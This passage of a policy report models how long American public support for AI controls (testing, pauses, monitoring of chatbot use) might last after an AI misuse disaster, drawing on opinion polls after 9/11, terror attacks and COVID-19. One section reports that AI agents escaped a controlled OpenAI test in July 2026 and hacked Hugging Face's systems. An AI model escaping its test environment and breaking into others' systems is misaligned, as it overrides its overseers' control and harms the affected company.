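These figures are percentages of the index, not percentage points of the public. The shift was about 40% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), enough to move the average respondent from relatively opposed to restrictions to relatively in favour. The apparent decline in the second index could be due to chance, so neither index shows clear evidence of fading. But most of the survey's interviews took place between June and September, so the last row mainly measures opinion in August and September.

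Epifanio and colleagues argue that the delay is evidence against the idea that the public panicked into giving up its freedoms. Within days, people were more afraid of another attack, yet they did not immediately want harsher laws. College graduates did not change their views, and Prime Minister Tony Blair's well-publicised speech announcing new measures on 5 August had no visible effect. Only people who had voted for the opposition Conservatives became more supportive of restrictions. In the first week, newspapers mostly described the bombings, and they discussed policy more afterwards, so the researchers suspect that the media persuaded people.

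The evidence that opinion did not change at all in the first week is weaker than this account implies. That comparison included only about 250 people, and support was slightly higher after the attack on all eight questions. The estimated increase on the privacy index was about 7.5%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The abstract of the version Epifanio and colleagues published in 2023 accordingly refers to "little change" in the first week. Fear could also have mattered without being enough by itself, if frightened people needed to hear of a measure before they could support it.

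If Americans reacted with the same delay in 2001, polls from the week of the attacks missed the peak in support. Harris found lower support for most surveillance powers in March 2002 than in September 2001, but two polls can't show whether it rose in between.

### Smaller and repeated attacks

Later British attacks suggest that scale affects how long fear lasts. *Are the effects of terrorism short lived* (2023) uses monthly internet surveys of about 1,300 people to follow opinion for four months after the London bombings, the 2007 attack on Glasgow airport and the 2013 murder of a soldier, Lee Rigby. Across the three attacks, the share of people who said the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting worse rose from about 52% to more than 75% within days.

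After the London bombings, perceived risk was still at its raised level two to four months later. After the other two attacks, it rose almost as sharply but began to fall within the month and then returned to normal or close to it. The effect of three foiled attacks on aircraft faded even faster. One was the failed Christmas Day bombing of 2009, after which Americans' preference for investigating threats over protecting privacy rose, then took an estimated eight months to lose half of that increase. The British and American results are not directly comparable, because the British surveys measured fear rather than support for a policy. The surveys' wording may also exaggerate how long fear lasted, since someone who had become no more afraid since July 2005 could still truthfully say in October that the risk had got worse.

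*Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, by Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, found little evidence that people grow used to terrorism and react less to new attacks, as some researchers have suggested. Across 837 estimates from Western countries, an Islamist attack moved political attitudes by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. The number of earlier attacks made little difference. Effects did become smaller between 2001 and 2019, but the trend vanished once the researchers accounted for the severity of the attacks, the country and the design of the studies. Studies of Americans tended to find larger effects, and they made up 63% of the studies before 2005 but 22% of the later ones.

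The researchers then compared two attacks near London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, both during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their views with the parties' positions. In the three days after the 2017 attack, users' support for tough security policies was 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the three days before. In 2019, after two more Islamist attacks in Britain, the difference was 0.12 to 0.13.

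Both effects were about as large two weeks later, when the data ended. The users had chosen to visit the website and were younger and better educated than the public, but weighting the samples to match the census hardly changed the results. Opinion moved within three days, faster than in 2005, perhaps because by 2017 people had heard years of argument about surveillance and detention. However, the two studies also used different questions.

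### COVID-19

In the pandemic, governments restricted movement, assembly and privacy for nearly everyone at once. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from the end of March 2020 to January 2021, and a longer survey in seven countries that spring. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect society's health and well-being. The researchers counted those who answered 6 or more as willing.

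Early in the pandemic, about 61% of Americans were willing to accept less liberty, compared with more than 80% of people in China and 42% in Japan. Nobody had asked the question before the pandemic, so we don't know how much willingness had risen. Across the countries, it fell by up to 0.2 standard deviations between late March and mid-June, as cases and worry declined. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure can't exceed 50 percentage points, so this was a fall of at most about 10 points in eleven weeks. We can't calculate a half-life from it without knowing the level before the pandemic and the level at which willingness stopped falling.

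The surveys are more useful on the role of fear. Alsan and colleagues used weekly changes in local deaths to isolate changes in health worries that weren't caused by people's political views. An increase of one standard deviation in worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 points. In a separate experiment, half the respondents learned how fast the virus could spread and saw pictures of overwhelmed hospitals, which made them more worried. There, an increase of one standard deviation in worry raised willingness by 16 points. These results are stronger evidence of cause than Davis's panel, in which changes in fear of terrorism did not significantly predict changes in support for liberties. Local deaths could have affected willingness in ways other than through worry, but the experiment largely avoids that problem.

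Again, people's general willingness to give up liberty did not show the conditions they attached to it. On average, respondents who had not seen the health information would let the government track infected people's phones only if this saved at least 49 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. They required 55 for tracking everyone.

Some of the group differences resembled those after 9/11. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans to sacrifice rights, much like the racial gap in the National Civil Liberties Survey. The education gap was reversed. Across the countries, people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, whereas in September 2001 American graduates worried more about restrictions than non-graduates did. This may be because poorer people had more to lose from a lockdown than from wiretapping.

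During the pandemic, Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to give up rights at every level of worry, though the gap was narrower among the most worried. Americans had been more united just after 9/11. The danger from the pandemic also continued every day, and willingness to give up rights fell by June, after cases had declined. After 9/11, people had to judge the danger from the absence of another attack.

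### Mass shootings

Mass shootings in the United States are sudden and violent, as 9/11 was, but the attackers are usually Americans acting without an organisation. Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about gun laws long before these shootings, and voters who already know their party's position have less reason to change their minds. Gun owners know that they would bear most of the restrictions. For these two reasons, support for stricter gun laws could rise less after a shooting, or fall back sooner, than support for security measures did after 9/11.

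Repeated shootings could have the opposite effect, because each one can renew support before the last increase has faded. They also make the half-life of an increase hard to measure, because a poll taken six months after one shooting may reflect the reaction to another.

The laws people consider also depend on who the attackers are. The San Bernardino attack of 2015 was a mass shooting, but its link to Islamist terrorism made it part of the debate about surveillance, and support for warrantless internet monitoring was higher afterwards. A similar shooting without that link would probably have led mainly to a debate about guns.

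### The shocks compared

The table gives each rise in standard deviations where possible. For the two American questions about necessary sacrifices, the conversion assumes that the views behind the yes-or-no answers follow a bell curve. The results are rough, and the estimate of the rise after Oklahoma City also assumes that opinion before the bombing was the same as in 1996. "Time to half" is how long it took for half of the rise to disappear, except in Gallup's series, where it is the half-life measured from January 2002. A dash marks missing data.

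| Shock and measure | Size of the rise | Time to half | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11: sacrifices necessary (Pew) | 29 points, or about 0.75 standard deviations | About 2 years | 11 points in August 2011, after a dip below the baseline in 2009 |
| 9/11: "all steps necessary" (Gallup) | – | About 3 to 5 months | 25% to 33% willing between September 2002 and 2015 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995: sacrifices necessary | 21 points, or about 0.54 standard deviations | At most 4 to 5 months | Nothing detectable after 11 months |
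| London, 2005: limits on privacy and expression | About 0.4 standard deviations | – | All of it, mainly in August and September |
| London Bridge, 2017: tough security policies | 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations | – | About the same after 2 weeks |
| London Bridge, 2019: tough security policies | 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations | – | About the same after 2 weeks |
| COVID-19: sacrificing one's own rights | – | – | Up to 0.2 standard deviations below the March level by mid-June 2020 |

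## What controls on AI do Americans already support?

Before 9/11, about a third of Americans thought curbing terrorism required giving up some civil liberties. Support for strict AI controls, meaning binding limits on building or using AI, starts much higher when the limits apply to companies. In polls from mid-2026, between 80% and 89% favoured independent testing, binding safety standards or a government power to block risky systems.

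A government could also restrict AI users by checking their identities or monitoring their chatbot conversations. Only these controls closely resemble the wiretaps and identity cards that pollsters asked about after 9/11. High support for testing companies' AI is therefore weak evidence that Americans would accept restrictions on themselves.

### Mandatory testing and licensing

The table combines results from four 2026 sources: Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, and MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, which covers a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre.

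| Control | Pollster and date | Sample | In favour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | 89 |
| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | 89 |
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | 86 |
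| The most powerful systems must have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 86 |
| The federal government can block a risky system | Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | 80 |
| A bipartisan government agency regulates AI | Harris, reported October 2026 | Voters | 74 |

Most of these proposals are easy to agree with. If Verasight's question used the word "risky", anyone who said no was in effect defending a dangerous product. Quinnipiac's result is more convincing because its question mentioned the drawback of slower development, and still only 9% were opposed.

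The AI Policy Institute reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative in its poll, and that majorities of both parties preferred them to a deregulatory approach. The institute advocates safety rules, so its wording needs more scrutiny. Voters had to choose between policies, which kept them from simply agreeing with everything, but the institute also chose the alternatives, and a sponsor can make its favoured policy look good by pairing it with weak ones. Quinnipiac, which doesn't advocate safety rules, found similarly high support for binding standards, so the institute's wording can't have created the whole majority.

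Support for regulation in general was already high a year earlier. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, also found majority support for government regulation and for testing by independent experts.

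Licensing would go further than most of the rules in the table. A company would need a regulator's approval before releasing a powerful system, whereas under a power to block, it could go ahead unless the regulator intervened. The closest available measure of support for licensing is the 80% who favoured a power to block, but some of them might not want to require every developer to get permission. People who want an agency to regulate AI also don't necessarily want it to issue licences.

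### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans want AI companies to at least slow down, but far fewer want them to stop. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian news report. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published the same month, also reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

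An earlier poll for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported one (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They wanted developers to stop developing advanced AI immediately until they had proved it safe. That support is about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, even though the institute's poll came before the incidents that could have made a pause more popular.

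The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative. Many people would probably accept a pause if it were the only proposal, but prefer something milder when they can choose it. Polls without a milder option therefore overstate how many people think a pause is the best policy, though they may be a reasonable measure of how many would tolerate one.

Fewer people favour a slowdown when they can easily say they are unsure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. About a third were unsure or did not answer, while about 4% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose none of its four options. Many of the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop may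 not have had a firm opinion before the interviewer called.

### Identity checks and monitoring of users

Recent national polls on AI offer much less evidence about controls on users than about controls on companies. None of the company controls in the table above would require users to give up any privacy. The two questionnaires in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, cover regulation, data centres, jobs and privacy, but not identity checks or the monitoring of conversations. Any baseline for support for these two measures has to come from questions about older technologies.

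The closest comparison to monitoring AI use is surveillance of communications. In AP-NORC's 2021 poll, support for surveillance without a warrant ranged from 14% for domestic calls to about 25% for internet searches, which are probably the most similar to questions people type into a chatbot. In Pew's 2013 experiment, mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points. Adding that to the figure for searches gives about 37%.

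A reasonable guess, therefore, is that 15% to 40% of Americans would support monitoring chatbot conversations, depending on the safeguards. The true figure could be below that range if people consider these conversations more private than searches, or above it if they object less because they know a company already stores them. Support could also depend on whether the company scanned for dangerous requests itself or gave the government access.

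Identity checks would probably be more popular. Most Americans favoured a national identity card after 9/11 and still did in 2004, but far fewer accepted monitoring of calls and e-mails. People seem to mind identifying themselves less than having their conversations monitored. But an identity check for a chatbot, unlike one at an airport, would attach a person's name to everything they typed, and support might fall if an interviewer pointed this out.

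Both measures would also affect most of the people answering the question. In Annenberg's summer survey, 79% of adults had used AI at least once in the past month, and 34% had used it many times or almost every day. Pew's 2002 test of the word "your" suggests that being personally affected would lower support.

In the same survey, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and only 6% expected it to help. That was the most negative balance among the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in its two surveys. This worry could increase support for rules on what companies do with data, but it could also make people oppose requiring companies to read their conversations. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew report, found that a majority wanted more control over how AI was used in their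 lives, and monitoring would give them less.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed news of those calls.

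The best baseline comes from Annenberg, which interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026. In February and March, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said so, a rise within sampling error. Interviewing ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, so hardly any of the answers can reflect that discovery.

General opinion of AI changed little afterwards. In late September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster described as little changed since March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but a 3-point change could easily be due to chance. The August poll also came after news of the July break-in,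 so it was not a true baseline.

There is also no sign of a surge in the share of people who think AI is developing too fast. It was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll from May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). It was 64% when AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters used different methods, which could hide a modest change in either direction, but probably not a large increase.

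Support for regulation did rise on one question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned pollster, but that is unlikely to explain a change between two of its own polls. The polls are ten months apart, so some of the increase could have come before July.

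The salience of AI changed much more. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on:

| Date | Chose AI as one of five priorities (%) |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 |
| August 2026 | 11 |
| September 2026 | 16 |
| October 2026 | 21 |

If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, chance could account for only about 3 points of the 10-point rise from August to October. Most of the rise came after the July break-in was public, so the resignation, the companies' warnings and the election campaign may have contributed more than the break-in. Since the share was still rising in October, these polls can't show how quickly such an effect fades.

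The break-ins are also a poor test of how Americans would react if people deliberately used AI to kill or injure many others. Nobody died, and no one had told the agents to attack. Americans have not yet faced the kind of AI event that more of them fear. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

### Party and age

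Democrats want more regulation of AI than Republicans do, but majorities of both parties want it. The table adds figures from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports on its poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80 | 61 | 58 |
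| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76 | – | 54 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 74 | 56 | 61 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News, October 2026) | 63 | 58 | 47 |

Republicans hold these views despite their own president's position. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China will gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But the gap between the parties could still depend partly on who is president, as it did for NSA surveillance. If a Democratic administration imposed strict controls, some Democrats might become more supportive and some Republicans more suspicious.

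Young adults, the age group most protective of liberties after 9/11, are now the most critical of AI. In ABC's October poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI, after improving for two years, worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. Distrust of AI companies and concern for privacy could lead the same young people to support testing but oppose monitoring.

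### Whom would people trust with control?

After 9/11, Americans who trusted the government were more willing to give it new powers. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans now have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

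Politicians' ratings on AI are little better. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. When it asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Annenberg found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while 33% were not sure.

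More Americans trust outside experts to regulate AI than trust a new federal agency. Navigator let respondents name the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, while 33% included a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Someone can want an agency to regulate AI and still trust experts more, so the 33% is consistent with the 74% in the Harris poll.

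Distrust could increase support for independent tests of AI and reduce support for monitoring people's conversations with it. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want independent tests, and testing would give a government they also distrust limited power over them personally. Monitoring would require them to trust the company or the government, and probably both, with their conversations. Fear after an attack might override this reluctance, as it may have done in 2001, but trust in government rose sharply in the weeks after 9/11 and might not rise after another attack.

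### Is the support wide but shallow?

Sceptics can argue that people say yes to regulating AI because saying yes requires nothing of them, and then think no more about it. Answers about the pace of AI development give this view some support, because part of the unease about AI may be unease about change in general. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, 66% said the pace of AI development was too fast, but 80% had said in September 2025 that the world in general was changing too fast.

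Wide support for AI controls also achieves less when voters give other issues higher priority. The share who named AI as a priority had tripled by Navigator's October poll, but it was still about level with the shares for crime and taxes, and far below inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). A representative could ignore the two-thirds who want more regulation if few of them would change their vote over it.

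Evidence from the November 2026 midterm elections seems to contradict this. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article from an Israeli news site, says that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their choice. But it does not name the pollster, and voters asked about issues one at a time may call many of them major. The figure also combines AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. The article says that 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres in the 2026 campaign, whereas none had between 2020 and 2024. It attributes the success of pro-regulation campaigners to their focus on jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of human extinction. Voters angry about a noisy data centre nearby might have no strong view on testing AI for its usefulness to terrorists.

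Most Americans favor a cautious approach to AI even when pollsters mention some of the drawbacks of caution. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. El Balad reports that 81% in Quinnipiac's poll put safety first, although 69% also considered it important to compete with China. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found a similar split between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The three pollsters worded their questions differently and got similar results, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the majorities.

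People who use AI heavily also support regulation. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users have more to lose from strict controls, but the pollsters did not tell them what they might lose. Slower progress and a weaker position against China would hurt companies or the country. Users might respond differently to a higher subscription price, the loss of a favourite tool or having to show a passport.

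People's first answers to a survey also don't show how they would respond to an organised campaign against a law. In Davis and Silver's survey, a single objection shifted many people's views on detention. The AI industry would have many objections to licensing or a pause, and plenty of money to publicise them. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions measure which policy voters prefer, but not whether they would still prefer it after hearing the best case against it.

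Annenberg's question about data centres shows how much opinion can change when AI affects people's own area. Opposition to new data centres in people's area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between its two surveys, and interviews with the same people confirmed the increase. Their answers about regulation barely changed. Local opposition to data centres grew among Democrats, independents and Republicans, without a deadly attack using AI to prompt it.

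## How long would the public back strict AI controls after a mass-casualty misuse event?

If someone used AI to kill many people, most Americans would probably keep supporting mandatory tests of AI models for years, because most already support them. Majority support for monitoring people's conversations with AI might last a few months or about a year, or might never appear. These are this report's own estimates, calculated from current AI polls and the speed at which opinion changed after 9/11. They rest on assumptions that nobody can check until such an event happens.

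### The formula

The calculation assumes that support jumps to a peak straight after the event and then falls towards its floor with a constant half-life:

support at time t = floor + excess × 2^(−t/half-life)

The excess here is the peak minus the floor. The window of public backing lasts until support drops to a chosen threshold, so its length is:

window = half-life × log₂((peak − floor) ÷ (threshold − floor))

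In a hypothetical example, public support for a control peaks at 75% and falls toward a floor of 50%, and the threshold is 60%. The half-life is 3 to 5 months, the range from Gallup's trade-off question for 2002.

1. The excess at the peak is 75 − 50 = 25 points.
2. The window closes when the excess has shrunk to 60 − 50 = 10 points.
3. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.5, or about 1.32 halvings.
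4. The window is therefore 1.32 × 3, or about 4 months, to 1.32 × 5, or about 6.6 months.

The next table uses the same peak and threshold but different floors. The last column uses two years, the time it took for half of the rise on Pew's question about necessary sacrifices to disappear.

| Floor | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 5 months | Half-life of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 months | 4 months | 19 months |
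| 50% | 4 months | 6.6 months | 32 months |
| 55% | 6 months | 10 months | 48 months |
| 59% | 12 months | 20 months | 96 months |
| 60% or more | Never closes | Never closes | Never closes |

If the floor is at or above the threshold, the window stays open even if the whole excess disappears. If the floor is just below the threshold, a few points make a large difference. Raising the floor from 50% to 59% triples the window. The peak matters less, since raising it from 75% to 85% with a floor of 50% adds only one and a half to two and a half months.

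### Current AI polls in the formula

For real controls, the simplest assumption is that support would eventually settle at its current level. Polls on company controls provide several estimates of that level. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) provides another. In that poll, 67% favoured halting work, until the rules were stricter, on AI that would surpass people at most tasks, while 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure.

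Two surveys give rough floors for public support for surveillance. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, 30% of respondents considered AI-powered mass surveillance necessary for safety, while 54% considered it too dangerous. 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 62% of 1,003 adult citizens said technology companies' greater obligation was to protect customers' data privacy, and 20% said it was to cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime.

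The size of the jump is also a guess. The table uses 17 points, the excess in Harris's question about monitoring phones and e-mail in September 2001, and 29 points, the rise on Pew's question. Both jumps followed 9/11, which killed nearly 3,000 people, and most attacks move opinion much less. The low end of each range assumes the shorter half-life and smaller jump, and the high end assumes the longer half-life and larger jump.

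| Position on AI | Support now, used as the floor (%) | Time above 50% | Time above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal power to block a risky system (Verasight, 2026) | 80 | Never closes | Never closes |
| Temporary pause (Verasight, 2025) | 67 | Never closes | Never closes |
| Federal oversight, least popular wording (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 59 | Never closes | 12 to 24 months |
| AI surveillance only of specific targets, with a warrant (ITIF, 2026) | 46 | 6 to 14 months | 1 to 5 months |
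| Companies should stop, when slowing down is also an option (Quinnipiac, 2026) | 30 | 0 to 3 months | Never opens |
| AI mass surveillance is necessary for safety (ITIF, 2026) | 30 | 0 to 3 months | Never opens |
| Companies should put cooperation with the government first (YouGov, 2026) | 20 | Never opens | Never opens |

Verasight and Quinnipiac both asked about a pause but got opposite results, probably because only Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an alternative. Majority support for a pause would last indefinitely if Verasight's question measures support, but three months at most if Quinnipiac's does. Wording also affects support for oversight. The AI Policy Institute found between 59% and 78% in favour across eight versions of its question, and only the lowest figure puts the floor below 60%.

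The event could also raise the floor, as 9/11 appears to have done on Opinion Dynamics' question about giving up personal freedom. If a disaster permanently raised support for warranted AI surveillance by even 5 points, from 46% to 51%, a majority would support it indefinitely. But the floor can also drop, as it did on AP-NORC's later questions about foreign surveillance.

### Fear

Fear would probably fade first. Half of the extra worry about one's own family disappeared within about nine days of its peak in October 2001, so most of the acute personal fear after an AI attack might be gone in a month or two. The share of Americans expecting another attack fell more slowly, from 85% toward a floor of just under 40%, and took about two months to get halfway there. At that rate, a majority would expect another attack for about four months.

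The formula predicts later answers to the same question poorly. It gives about 40% for early September 2002, but Gallup found that 60% expected terrorism within weeks. At the time, the anniversary was approaching and war with Iraq was under discussion. Four months is closer to a minimum, because it applies only if nothing else frightens people.

The comparison with 9/11 is weakest if the weapon is a disease. The hijackers killed their victims in one morning, but an engineered pathogen could keep killing for months, and fear might not start to decline until cases fell.

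### General willingness

Pew's question about whether the average person must give up some civil liberties is the best model for general willingness, because Pew asked it both before and just after the attacks. Among people with an opinion, 32% said yes in the 1990s and 61% did in September 2001. If willingness to accept AI controls peaked at 61% and then fell toward 32%, it would stay above half for two to three months at the rate of decline in Gallup's series, or about 16 months at the rate in Pew's.

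Nobody can narrow that range much, because the two series moved at different speeds. Demand for "all steps necessary" would probably fade sooner. Gallup never recorded majority support for that option.

The questions also concerned basic liberties, which limits the comparison. Many people might see giving their name to use a chatbot as a smaller sacrifice than accepting a wiretap, so they could accept AI controls for longer than either series suggests.

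### Controls resembling airport screening

Testing a model before release is much like checking a passenger before a flight. Both are routine checks for danger, and both would address the method the attackers had used. Support for stronger airport checks had fallen only about 10 points by 2006. If support for model testing fell by a similar amount from its present 80% to 89%, it would remain far above either threshold.

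This is the safest of the four estimates, mainly because it hardly depends on the comparison with 9/11. Support is already high without a disaster, and once that baseline exceeds the threshold, it doesn't matter how quickly any extra support fades.

The comparison between airport screening and AI model testing is imperfect, though. Travellers can see a scanner working, but few people will see a model being tested or be able to judge whether the test was any good. Testing also doesn't burden most people directly, so it should be more popular than screening until it delays or removes a product they want. Random scans and pat-downs, which people found intrusive, lost support after 2011. Licensing and a long pause could lose support too if they became expensive.

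### Controls resembling surveillance

Monitoring chatbot conversations is most like monitoring phones and e-mail, since in both cases someone reads words that people thought were private. In Harris's series, the amount by which support exceeded its later floor halved in four to five months. Support for monitoring chatbot conversations is probably somewhere between 15% and 40% now. Neither of the assumed jumps would produce a majority if support started at 15%, but if it started at 40%, a majority would last roughly two to eight months.

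Requiring a warrant would help considerably, as the 6 to 14 months in the table suggest. But ITIF asked about the government using AI to watch people, not about the government watching how people use AI. YouGov's question about companies sharing data is closer to the latter, and its 20% result is much less encouraging for supporters of monitoring.

Harris also asked about powers for dealing with suspects, so its figures may overstate support for scanning everyone's conversations for signs of a weapons plot.

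Identity checks fall between testing and monitoring. In the National Civil Liberties Survey, a majority still favoured a national identity card in 2004. If people treated identity checks for AI the same way, majority support could last for years, but no poll provides a baseline for that support.

### What would change the length of the window?

Repeated attacks would most reliably lengthen the window of public support. In the hypothetical example, a half-life of four months gives a window of 5.3 months. If a second attack after four months returned support to its peak, the window would last 9.3 months in total, and an attack every five months would keep it open indefinitely. The record supports assuming a full rebound, because Germann and colleagues found little sign that people react less as attacks accumulate.

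If people doubted that AI contributed to the deaths, the window would be shorter or might never open. Suppose the full 25-point jump occurs only among people who believe AI made the attack possible. If 60% believe it, overall support rises by 15 points and the window lasts about 2 to 3 months instead of 4 to 6.6. If 40% believe it, support only just reaches 60% and the window never opens.

Such doubt is likely after a biological attack. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay arguing for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, points out that a pathogen may carry no sign that its makers used AI. The company that ran the model might find the relevant conversations if it had kept them, but it would also have to be willing to disclose them. Attackers could also divide the work among several accounts and models. An AI-assisted cyberattack might be easier to identify, for example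 by how quickly the attackers changed their code.

An identifiable enemy could prolong or shorten public support for strict AI controls. A foreign group with hidden supporters might keep people afraid, as Mueller and Stewart think al-Qaeda did. It might also draw attention away from AI. After 9/11, though, many Americans blamed airport security as well as the attackers.

Low trust in government would shorten public support for monitoring more than support for testing, especially if trust did not surge after the attack as it did in 2001.

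Democrats and Republicans would be less divided over the goal of controlling AI than over how to do it. In Labow's poll, they gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control. In ITIF's survey, 63% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans called AI mass surveillance too dangerous. That survey was taken under a Republican president, and the experience of NSA surveillance suggests that the gap could narrow or reverse under a Democratic one, though the share of all Americans who hold that view might barely change.

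Daily reliance on AI would make burdensome controls harder to sustain. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% almost constantly. But most Americans in a 2010 poll had not flown in the past year, so airport screening rarely inconvenienced them. A pause on new models might annoy users less than identity checks because it would leave existing tools in place.

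Abuse of one of the new powers would shorten the time the public supported that power. More people came to think that the Bush administration had gone too far, and opposition to internet monitoring grew after Snowden's disclosures, but neither change ended support for airport checks. A scandal over police reading chatbot conversations might similarly leave support for model testing intact.

### Would an AI disaster produce strong regulation?

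People who write about AI policy often call an AI disaster short of human extinction a "warning shot", and they disagree about whether it would lead to strong rules. The most confident prediction comes from *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. It replied to people who expected governments to ignore an AI disaster because those governments had learned so little from COVID-19.

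lc considers nuclear power a better precedent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, did not conclusively kill anyone, yet activists then won regulations that made new American plants uneconomic. People tend to see a pandemic as a natural event, lc argues, whereas a disaster at a technology company supplies an industry to blame. The long-term response would therefore look like the one to 9/11, with "a TSA and a war in the wrong country" as well as new agencies and bigger intelligence budgets.

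The polls support the part of this argument about blame, since in September 2001 far more Americans strongly favoured restrictions on air travel than easier monitoring of private communications. But lc was imagining an accident caused by a laboratory. In a mass-casualty misuse event, people would do the killing, and the company could present itself as another of their victims. After 9/11, the government secretly adopted surveillance that most people opposed, so strong AI regulation might also take the form the public likes least.

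Rob Bensinger, replying to lc, called the post's title too confident. He thought a disaster could either delay or speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and did not expect it to turn a failing response into a reasonable one. Another commenter observed that nuclear regulation had largely spared the military. By analogy, a government might stop the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on. Opinion polls cannot show how a government would treat its own projects, but the NSA programme shows that officials can exempt security work from the limits people want.

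Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) takes a more conditional view. The British think tank argues that a crisis could bring rapid and binding international rules if governments prepare for it. It compares three crises:

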